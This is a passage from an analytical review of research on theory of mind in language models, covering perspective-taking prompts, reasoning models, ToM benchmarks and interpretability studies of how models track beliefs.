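*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, including JSON, on tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing. Most of the six open-weight models lost accuracy when answering in a set format, and merely requesting the format caused most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing as long as the software did not also enforce the format.

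Prompts that specify a format are usually longer, so length may confound such comparisons. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) controlled for length with a prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 62.3% with chain of thought, 53.7% with detailed prose and 34.3% with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored about 89% with all three. Fan concludes that formats hurt models already near their limits.

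That conclusion fits Jeon and Lee's results, in which filtering did worst with the weaker models. The smaller Llama 2 failed to produce valid JSON for more than 95% of the questions, a problem GPT-4o did not have, so they left the smaller Llama 2 out of the PercepToM runs.

If the format is the problem, models should recover when they reason freely before filling it in. Lee and colleagues found that this order restored most of the lost accuracy, and Fan found the same. In a similar test by Jeon and Lee, GPT-3.5 wrote a free-form account of what the character did and did not know, removed everything except the known events, and answered from what was left. This variant scored 81.2% on BigToM's false beliefs, closer to PICTURE's 86.0% than to SimToM's 70.4%. On FANToM it scored only 34.6%, against 58.1% for PICTURE.

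Jeon and Lee take this as further evidence against strict formats. The FANToM result points to another cause, because the format cannot have prevented the model from reasoning in the first step. In the mathematics studies, the later step only reformats a finished solution. In FANToM, the later step deletes the statements that Richard does not know about Elena's remarks, and the model has to answer without them. Losing those statements probably did more harm than the format.

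### Shoes-of-Others prefilling

PICTURE and SimToM both depend on a character having missed something. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, wanted a method that would also work when no character has missed anything. They use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Those words are "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes", with the character's name in place of A.

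They tested it on two multiple-choice datasets with four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. ToMATO has about 5,400 questions about conversations, and the English part of ToMBench has another 2,400, mostly about short narratives. Both cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, but lack the changes to the world that SimToM's filter relies on. In one ToMATO conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan about his struggling restaurant, and the model must say how Ethan thinks Liam feels. Ethan hears every word, so a filter would have nothing to remove.

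The table gives accuracy on first-order questions, with ToMATO before the slash and ToMBench after it. One control starts the answer with "Let's think step by step" instead, and the other puts the sentence about shoes at the end of the prompt.

| Model | Zero-shot | "Step by step" as prefill | "Shoes" in the prompt | "Shoes" as prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.5 / 49.3 | 65.1 / 48.1 | 67.1 / 50.5 | 67.6 / 52.1 |
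| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 / 49.2 | 64.0 / 54.6 | 51.6 / 46.0 | 67.5 / 59.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.4 / 66.0 | 80.0 / 61.3 | 82.7 / 67.6 | 83.1 / 68.0 |

Shoes-of-Others prefilling has the highest average in every row of the results, but two of the three models gained less than 3 points over a zero-shot prompt. The smaller Llama gained 12.6 points on ToMATO, but it gained 9.1 when its answer started with "Let's think step by step" instead. Referring to another person's shoes added 2.5 to 6.7 points over that control. Shinoda and colleagues could not prefill answers for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini because OpenAI doesn't offer the option. They put the sentence in the prompt instead, which didn't raise either model's average on either dataset.

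Another control replaced the character's name with "others". With "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", the smaller Llama's score on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4%, and with "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others" it fell to 16.2%. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the model needs the name to guide its reasoning. But 16.2% is well below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to choose any option. If so, the control is weak evidence about perspective-taking.

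Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the method works by making the written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better explains the model's answer. GPT-4o mini compared the reasoning produced by the Shoes-of-Others and step-by-step prefills and usually called a tie. For the larger Llama on ToMBench, it preferred the step-by-step version more often (12.5% of cases against 9.5%), although accuracy was 6.7 points higher with Shoes-of-Others. The researchers also told GPT-4o mini to solve the question and compare both replies with its own answer, so it may have judged correctness more than faithfulness. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains either, since on ToMBench the more accurate replies were slightly shorter on average.

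### What writing down ignorance contributes

These methods show that deleting parts of the story is only one of several ways to help a model. Models are also capable of inhibition, at least in Jeon and Lee's purely behavioural sense. It is harder to determine whether the instruction helps a model use what it has inferred about the character or only makes a different answer more likely.

Jeon and Lee's tests of the wording suggest that PICTURE's question about what the character knows both pushes the model towards the outdated location and improves its overall accuracy. Six versions of the question gave GPT-3.5 false-belief scores between 82.3% and 83.5% on ToMi. Replacing the question with "It's a beautiful day" lowered the score to 57.8%, but "Completely ignore what Nina thinks" (with the relevant character's name) still gave 76.7%. Compared with the remark about the weather, this instruction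 raised false-belief accuracy by 19 points but overall accuracy by less than 1 point, so merely mentioning what a character thinks seems to push the model towards the outdated location. PICTURE's question does more than that, since it raised overall accuracy by almost 7 points over the weather remark.

The rules in the ToMi prompt don't explain this improvement. GPT-3.5 scored 66.6% across all ToMi questions using chain of thought with those rules, and 77.5% using PICTURE. Both prompts included the whole story, the rules and an instruction to reason step by step. About 4 of the 11 points come from factual questions, which GPT-3.5 often got wrong using chain of thought with rules. The figures for chain of thought with rules match those of Wilf and colleagues almost exactly, so Jeon and Lee may have copied them instead of running the prompt again.

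Jeon and Lee compare filtering to cheating in the Stroop test, where people see colour names printed in ink of a different colour, such as "blue" in red ink, and must name the ink colour. Removing the events a character missed is like changing the printed word to "red". But PICTURE also helps the model. Its second call contains notes that mark each unseen event as unknown to the character, as if people taking the Stroop test had first written the ink colour beside each word. The model then has to read the notes correctly, but it doesn't have to keep track of what Nina doesn't know without them.

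In the first call, the model itself must work out what the character missed. Jeon and Lee examined 50 wrong answers on ToMi and found that 80% contained a mistake about what the character knew. In one case, Emma watches Alexander move some peas and then leaves, but GPT-3.5 wrote that she left before he moved them. Its answer followed from that false statement, and a filter that wrongly deleted the move would have led to the same answer.

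In the other 20%, the model left out a necessary step. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to say where Logan thinks Lucas will look for some broccoli, which Logan moved after Lucas had gone. It correctly listed what Logan knew but never wrote that Lucas had missed the move, and it answered with the new location. PICTURE prompts for only one character's knowledge, and here the model did not work out the other's without writing it down. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often the model succeeds at this.

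## What models do without a perspective prompt

GPT-3.5 made some of its mistakes because it never wrote down which events each character had missed. Developers train many newer models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. That chain often covers what each character knows, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. If it does so reliably, a separate filtering step adds little.

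### Classic stories and altered versions

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports psychological tests of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, with Claude run with and without extended reasoning. Full marks required a correct answer and a correct explanation. Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the Sally test, on a second-order question. Scores were also close to perfect on stories about lies, sarcasm and bluffing.

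The Sally test had only three stories for each order, and models' training data probably included many versions of it. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote 14 new questions, based on the small changes to classic stories that Tomer Ullman used to make GPT-3 fail in 2023. On ten of them, Claude scored 100% with extended reasoning and 70% without it. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without extended reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

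No model solved the other four questions, though GPT-5 earned half marks on two. In these stories the moved object is in plain sight, either in a transparent container or on top of something. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should see the flower. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect the problem requires picturing the scene. A perspective filter would have led to the same wrong answer, because it deletes Lin's move and the story never mentions Adu seeing the flower.

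The written reasoning often included unprompted perspective-taking. In a story about a seat saved for an absent friend, Claude noted that Ama had been at a rehearsal all morning and so probably didn't know that the friend had gone home sick. This resembles PICTURE's statements of ignorance more than SimToM's filter, because nothing is removed from the story. The written reasoning is weak evidence of how Claude reached its answer, because Anthropic releases only a summary of it and written reasoning does not always match what determined the answer.

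De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's correction about the shoe box fits that view. But turning off extended reasoning doesn't undo Claude's reasoning training, so comparing its answers with and without extended reasoning can't show what that training added.

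### More reasoning and the outdated answer

Models look less capable on benchmarks that include true-belief questions. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. Some models have an "effort" setting that controls how much they reason.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
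| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly and most of the true-belief questions wrongly, while its average score stayed the same. Its bias measure c, calculated as before, went from about 0 to −1.6, a very strong bias toward the outdated location. Its sensitivity (d′) also rose from 0.7 to 2.0, though the 2.0 is unstable because the false-belief score is so close to 100%. The model o1 shows the same bias, but more reasoning effort weakened it somewhat.

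Filtering can't correct errors on true-belief stories, because a correct filter leaves those stories unchanged. A filter could help on false-belief stories, but o1 is already almost perfect on them.

BigToM leaves little room for improvement either, since all 14 models and settings in the same set of results scored between 93.6% and 99.2% on a corrected version. FANToM is still difficult under its strictest scoring. The reasoning models o1-preview and R1 scored 44.4% and 37.9%, while GPT-4o scored 11.1%, so reasoning seems to make a model's answers more consistent with one another.

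### Long responses and lists of options

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without extended reasoning. It tested them on ToMATO, ToMBench and Hi-ToM, which has 15 answer options per question.

| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
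| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts in every comparison on ToMBench and worse in every comparison on ToMATO. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed and depended heavily on the order of the question. On first-order questions, which are the most like the Sally test, every reasoning model beat its counterpart. On fourth-order questions, R1 got 19.6% right, while V3 got 60.8%.

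Most of R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM came in very long responses, around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning causes models to make mistakes on complex questions. They support this with two further tests. In one, o3's score on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. In the other, stopping Qwen3 8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens (word fragments) and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

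A simpler possible explanation is that many of R1's long responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token, and R1's errors cluster close to this length. Making Qwen3 answer after 1,500 tokens would prevent it from running out of space, whether or not longer reasoning was also causing errors. More effort would bring o3 closer to the limit too, if the limit applied to its hidden reasoning. But running out of space probably doesn't explain everything, since reasoning models also lost on ToMATO, where errors were less concentrated in long responses.

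Removing the answer options from Hi-ToM raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3 8B's score with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In their written reasoning, models shown the options tended to look for a justification for each one instead of working through the events, which may explain the gains. The output limit could also account for some of the improvement, since a model without 15 options to check may write less and reach the limit less often.

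Both studies find that reasoning helps with simple first-order stories and that models often fail on questions they are able to answer. But de Haan and colleagues find that long reasoning makes answers more reliable, while Gong and colleagues find that it often does harm when beliefs are deeply nested. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. De Haan and colleagues used a few short stories, on which long reasoning has little opportunity to go wrong. Gong and colleagues used hard questions with an output limit that put long reasoning at a disadvantage.

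### Filtering with newer models

Recent models have the most room to improve on Hi-ToM's higher-order questions, so a filter might still help there. Lei and colleagues obtained a perfect score on this benchmark with GPT-5.4, which is encouraging, although their method does more than filter.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, by Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, includes results for SimToM on the Hi-ToM and OpenToM benchmarks. In OpenToM's stories, characters with different preferences move objects, and the questions are about the consequences, such as whether someone thinks a basket has become less full. In the table, "best other prompt" means the best of chain of thought, a prompt listing the mental states to track, and the two-prompt version of SymbolicToM. The last column is for prompts that included up to four other questions about the same story with their correct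 answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain prompt | SimToM, adapted | Best other prompt | Answered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hi-ToM | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| | OpenToM | 40.5 | 45.6 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hi-ToM | 41.4 | 41.8 | 47.5 | 60.3 |
| | OpenToM | 42.5 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-oss 20B | Hi-ToM | 32.6 | 31.7 | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| | OpenToM | 35.6 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 28.9 |

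Among the prompts without examples, the adapted SimToM was the best in only one of the six cases, Qwen on OpenToM. It raised OpenToM scores by about five points for both Qwen and Llama, but had no clear effect on Hi-ToM scores for any model.

These results provide little evidence about true filtering, because the second call still contains the original story. The first call also differs from SimToM's, since it includes the question and asks the model to infer beliefs as well as list events. The models also have only 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results can't establish how a filter would affect a 2026 frontier model.

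### Recognising a belief and using it

Saxena and colleagues mainly study a different problem, in which a model correctly identifies what someone knows but then predicts their behaviour as if they knew more. GPT-3.5 had this problem on BigToM.

SimpleToM, a benchmark by Yuling Gu and others, tests the two abilities separately. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories, written without words such as "sees" or "thinks". In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after reading that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two options.

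For the reminder prompt in the next table, the model first answers the question about awareness, and the researchers then put that question and the model's own answer before the question about behaviour or reasonableness. The "answered example" is a behaviour question about a similar story, with the correct answer.

| Model | Prompt | Awareness | Behaviour | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
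| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| | Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| | Answered example | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |
| | Reminder | 83.6 | 62.0 | 85.4 |
| | Answered example | 81.2 | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-oss 20B | Plain | 100.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| | Reminder | 100.0 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| | Answered example | 100.0 | 73.4 | 26.8 |

Llama almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, yet usually predicted that she would report it. Reminding Llama only of what it had already said more than doubled its accuracy at predicting behaviour. Saxena and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators found a similar effect with GPT-4o, whose score on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%.

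The awareness scores may exaggerate what the models understand. In every story the person lacks the key information, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. SimpleToM has no matched stories in which Mary sees the mould to serve as a control, as true-belief questions do in other tests. Scores far below 50% also suggest a bias. GPT-oss called Mary's purchase unreasonable almost every time, as if judging her by the facts rather than by what she knew.

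The scoring method probably disadvantaged GPT-oss, a reasoning model. Saxena and colleagues compared how probable each option was as the next piece of text, which gave the models no chance to reason before answering. Even when their chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, they apparently scored the options immediately. The gap might therefore be smaller for the same models in normal use.

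The SimpleToM paper did not test the SimToM prompt. A true filter would delete the sentence about the mould, leaving a story in which Mary carries an ordinary can to the cashier. Her behaviour should then be easy to predict.

### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses about the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to infer behaviour from a mental state, or they may have the relevant knowledge but not reliably apply it when they answer in the usual way.

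Llama's improvement with the reminder shows that the plain score understates what the model can achieve, and it seems to favour unused competence. The first hypothesis can also explain the improvement, because Llama may be unable to use Mary's ignorance to answer a question about her behaviour unless the prompt connects the two. The reminder would then supply the step that the model cannot do. The small gain on reasonableness, from 26.2% to 34.0%, shows that stating what Mary knows is not always enough.

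Results from prompts with answered examples are even harder to interpret. The right answer about behaviour is always what an unaware person would do, so a model may be able to copy that pattern from one example. If the example had helped Llama make better use of Mary's beliefs, its scores on both behaviour and reasonableness should have improved, but behaviour rose to 66.0% while reasonableness fell to 14.0%.

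The researchers also tried training on the answered questions. Before each test question, they briefly adjusted a small set of added weights, and they reset them afterwards. Combined with the reminder, this raised Llama's score on behaviour to 69.7%. On Hi-ToM, training on answers raised Llama's score from 41.4% to 54.4%, while training on the text of the stories alone made no difference. The answers evidently helped, but they could have done so by providing facts about the story, practice with the format, or a way to use knowledge the model already had.

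Failures don't settle whether models have the capacity either, since a better prompt might succeed. On DynToM, which follows people's changing mental states through five scenes, the researchers gave the models a table of the correct states. Overall accuracy was only 42.2% for Qwen, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss, with chance at about 14%. The models may lack the capacity, or they may have had trouble reading the table, and Saxena and colleagues leave the question open.

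A better test would include stories in which Mary notices the mould. A model that uses her beliefs should predict that she pays if she hasn't noticed the mould and reports it if she has. If reminders only push models towards predicting that she pays, they should make predictions worse for the stories in which she notices.

### Taking a perspective unasked

All of these tests draw attention to a particular person's point of view, and SimToM depends on their doing so. In ordinary cooperation, nobody asks what a partner knows, so one has to notice that the partner's knowledge matters.

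*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in which model-controlled agents, usually two or three, work together in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and may send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach that cabinet. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that the agents could complete it when each had all the others' information, so most failures should come from poor coordination rather than trouble moving around the house. At the end, the researchers also asked the agents directly what their partners knew.

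On the hard tasks, the seven models averaged 45.0% on these direct questions but completed only about 5% of their attempts. No model completed any task in all three attempts. Of 40 failures examined, 37 were breakdowns in coordination. In one, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter.

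However, the gap is not general. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of attempts and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The hard tasks came from a generator that worked largely from examples on which leading models had failed. This selects for tasks that models can't complete, but not for hard questions about beliefs, and Gemini-Pro's score on the questions rose to 63.3% on the hard tasks. Judging by the percentages, the results also seem to cover only 40 tasks of each kind.

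In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 in a persuasion game. The persuader had to get a simple program to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The program lacked four of nine facts about the proposals. Revealing two of those four would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but revealing everything would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader therefore needed to find out which facts the program already had and what it valued.

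When the game described the target's mental state to the persuader, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When the persuader had to ask for this information, o3 succeeded only 6% of the time, no better than chance, and people 29%. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (an average of 4.7 against 6.1) and revealed more facts (5.3 against 2.5). Unlike Llama on SimpleToM, o3 could use a description of someone's mental state when it had one, but it didn't gather enough information to work one out itself. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that o3 lacks a causal understanding of minds, though they accept that weak planning or the program's terse replies could also explain the result.

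In a second experiment, people played the program's part, and o3 did much better. It persuaded them 51% of the time without seeing what they knew or valued, compared with 34% for human persuaders. People may volunteer information that the program would not have revealed, and they respond to rhetoric, so a model can persuade them without working out what they know.

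## Evidence from inside the models

A correct answer about Noor doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers with access to a model's weights record its internal state while it processes a story, alter part of that state, and see whether the answer changes. In *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, Aoki and Kawahara (2025) used this approach to look for simulation, comparing a model's state on a full story about Noor with its state on a filtered version that puts "you" in her place.

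### Activations, linear maps and interventions

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer adds to the values it receives, and the model uses the last token's final activations to choose the next token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a name near the start of a story can affect the answer at the end. Both models in Aoki and Kawahara's study have 80 layers and use 8,192 numbers to represent each token at each layer.

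Researchers often study what information a model's activations contain by using a probe, a small linear map that outputs numbers, each a weighted sum of the activations. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and others probed two models of about 7 billion parameters. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their probes could separately recover what the protagonist of a false-belief story believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe.

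A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue but that the cup is red. From the activations at the colour words, a probe could tell perfectly whether a colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the part of those activations that controlled which colour the model named did not separate the two. The researchers located this part using questions about Anna's belief, and it still had roughly nine-tenths of its full effect when they used it to change answers about reality.

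To find out what information a model uses to answer, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They usually run the model on two texts and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, the copied activations contained information that the model uses.

### Comparing Noor's story with "your" story

Aoki and Kawahara tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on BigToM. To filter the false-belief version of each story, they deleted the last two sentences, which in Noor's story describe the swap of oat milk for almond milk and state that she missed it. GPT-4o mini then changed "Noor" to "you" in the story and question, and to "I" in the answer options. The result is close to what a perfect SimToM filter would produce, except that the story and question are also in the second person. Aoki and Kawahara retold the true-belief version in the same way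 but kept every sentence, so "you" see the swap.

For each story, they recorded three lists of activations at the last token of the prompt, all from the same layer:

- x, from the whole false-belief story about Noor
- y, from the filtered story about "you"
- ỹ, from the true-belief story about "you"

For y and ỹ, they ran each prompt with the answer options in both orders and averaged the activations. This was meant to remove any trace of whether the right answer was "a" or "b".

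If a model answers questions about Noor by putting itself in her place, they reasoned, then x should contain something like y. They therefore looked for a linear map W that predicts y from x. They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ ‖Wx − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The sum is over the training stories, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large weights, and λ = 0.0001 sets the balance between them. Aoki and Kawahara call this map the perspective projection.

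A map that predicts well would show only a correlation. For the causal test, they replaced x with a new list x̃, chosen so that the map's output would move towards ỹ:

x̃ = the x′ that minimises ‖Wx′ − ỹ‖² + α‖x′ − x‖²
= (WᵀW + αI)⁻¹(Wᵀỹ + αx)

Here I is the identity matrix, and α controls how close x̃ stays to the original. The model then finished its computation from x̃. The prompt still stated that Noor did not see the swap. But if the model was relying on a simulated version of her situation, that version should now include the swap, and the answer should change from oat milk to almond milk.

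The intervention changed answers mostly at intermediate values of α. At small values, the intervention disrupted Llama so badly that it answered with something other than "a" or "b", and at large values the intervention had no effect.

The control intervention used y in place of ỹ. Since y comes from a story in which the pitcher still contains oat milk, a good map should leave the answer unchanged, and any changed answers reflect errors in the map. The net effect is the proportion of answers that changed to almond milk with ỹ minus the proportion that did so with y, so a perfect score is 1.

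The largest net effects were 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, both at layer 75. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation theory may partly explain how these models answer. They acknowledge that the effects are far below 1 and that the models may also use heuristics.

### How strong the evidence for simulation is

Aoki and Kawahara kept only the stories whose false-belief question the model had answered correctly, which were 198 of 200 for Llama and 196 for Qwen. They fitted the map on four-fifths of these stories and tested it on the rest, a small set of about 40 for each model. A net effect of 0.23 is therefore about nine answers, and 0.20 is about eight.

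Each figure is also the best result from 176 settings (16 layers × 11 values of α) on the same test stories. The table shows the net effects around the two peaks.

| Model and layer | α = 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama, layer 75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Llama, layer 80 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
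| Qwen, layer 70 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, layer 75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, layer 80 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

A negative figure means the control changed more answers than the real intervention did. The lowest values were −0.10 for Llama and −0.12 for Qwen, so chance alone can apparently produce differences of four or five answers.

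Searching many settings makes a result like Llama's peak more likely to arise by chance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that at the peak, nine answers changed with ỹ and none with y, the most favourable case. If both interventions were equally likely to change an answer, there would be a 1 in 512 chance that all nine went the predicted way. Across 176 independent settings, the chance of at least one result that good would be nearly 30%. The true chance is probably lower, because neighbouring settings give related results and many settings changed no answers.

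The peaks are probably not pure noise, because they fall in the same layer and Qwen's net effect there was at least 0.10 for five consecutive values of α. But picking the best setting after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. Choosing the layer and α on one set of stories and measuring the effect on another would give a fairer estimate.

The map is another weak point because it has about 67 million weights (8,192 × 8,192), and Aoki and Kawahara fitted it on fewer than 160 stories. A map that flexible can match its training stories closely even if the two kinds of state have no interesting relation, so it could suggest a simulation that isn't there. It could also miss a real one, because it responds only to patterns of activation that occurred in those stories.

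Steele and colleagues discuss a related warning from Denis Sutter and others, who showed that unrestricted maps can make any network appear to follow any algorithm. A linear map avoids the worst of this problem. Steele and colleagues also measured what a randomly chosen part of the activations could do, and checked that removing the part they identified damaged the model's ordinary answers. Aoki and Kawahara report neither check.

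Even a large and reliable effect could be explained by the map carrying over only the answer. The right answer is oat milk for both Noor's story and the filtered version about "you", and almond milk for the true-belief version. Just before a model replies, its activations contain its answer, however it arrived at it, so pushing them towards ỹ could just push the answer towards almond milk. A model that had applied a rule to the words "does not see" would respond in the same way.

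The position of the peaks makes this more likely. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied an earlier Llama model of the same size and found that the word the model would give as its answer reached the last token between layers 52 and 56, or slightly later on BigToM. By layer 75, such a model has probably computed the answer, oat milk, and only has to select a letter. The timing may differ in Aoki and Kawahara's study because their models, unlike those of Prakash and colleagues, chose between options. This argument also doesn't explain Llama's smaller effects of 0.18 and 0.17 at layers 45 and 55.

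Aoki and Kawahara could test the alternative by fitting the map to filtered stories that keep Noor's name and ask what is in the pitcher rather than what anyone believes. If the effect stayed the same, replacing Noor with "you" would not help explain it.

The models' near-perfect accuracy also limits the study. Simulation theory predicts that the map will fit worse when a model gets Noor's belief wrong, but Llama failed only twice and Qwen four times, which is too few for a useful comparison. The high accuracy also means that the intervention can only turn correct answers into wrong ones.

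### Lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues do not mention simulation when they explain how models answer such questions. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

They propose that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and attaches the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the prompt and looks back for the drink with matching labels. The match gives the model the drink's own label, "second drink", which it uses to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

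In *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues copied last-token activations from Llama-3-70B's run on one story into its run on another. In the original story, the first drink is beer and Carla has coffee. In the story they copied from, Carla's cup of tea comes first and Bob's bottle of water second. When they copied the activations at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", so the activations must have represented something like "the first drink". When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. It is hard to see how a model that had memorised answers would produce "beer", and the paper concludes that models follow a coherent algorithm. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results.

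None of this requires the model to reason about minds. The model could use the same links between Carla, the cup and the coffee to answer what Carla put in the cup. Beliefs matter only when the story also says who can see whom, for example, that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. If a character didn't see a container being filled, the right answer to what that character believes it contains is "unknown".

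Prakash and colleagues found that the model processes information about visibility in a separate step. They took a story in which one character couldn't see the other's actions and copied in activations from a story in which the character could. At layers 10 to 23, copying the activations of the sentences about visibility was enough to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. After layer 31, copying the activations of the question and answer tokens was enough. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they copied both. The researchers infer that the model retrieves information from the visibility sentences during those middle layers. They are less sure what it retrieves, but suspect it is the observed character's label.

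In this procedure, the model seems to start with what Carla did and add what she saw, whereas a perspective filter removes what she missed. If that is right, the model has nothing to filter out, because Bob's beer enters Carla's view only if she observed him.

Some of this may reflect the design of the task. The prompt tells the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that it should answer "unknown" otherwise, so the experiment can't show whether a model would handle visibility the same way without those rules. Nobody moves or swaps anything either, so characters can be ignorant but never hold false beliefs. Partial tests on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, found similar steps at similar layers, but the model stored the information in different parts of its activations. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and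 drink, none of the three models could reliably answer questions that depended on visibility.

### Beliefs and outdated photographs

If models answer belief questions by keeping records of this kind, they should be able to use the same mechanism to answer questions about things that have no mind. Suppose someone photographs the key in the drawer, and Omar then moves it to the jar. The photograph still shows the key in the drawer, just as Nina still believes it is there. To answer a question about the photograph, the model must also keep an old state separate from the current one, but there is no one whose perspective it could take.

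Sahin (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, compares how Qwen2.5-14B handles beliefs and photographs. The matched prompts varied what a character believed, what was true and which answer was correct. Sahin found attention heads in the middle layers that tracked whether an earlier representation still matched the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was a belief or a photograph. Other heads, in later layers, retrieved the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting mismatches with reality, and has neither circuitry reserved for minds nor memorised stories to draw on.

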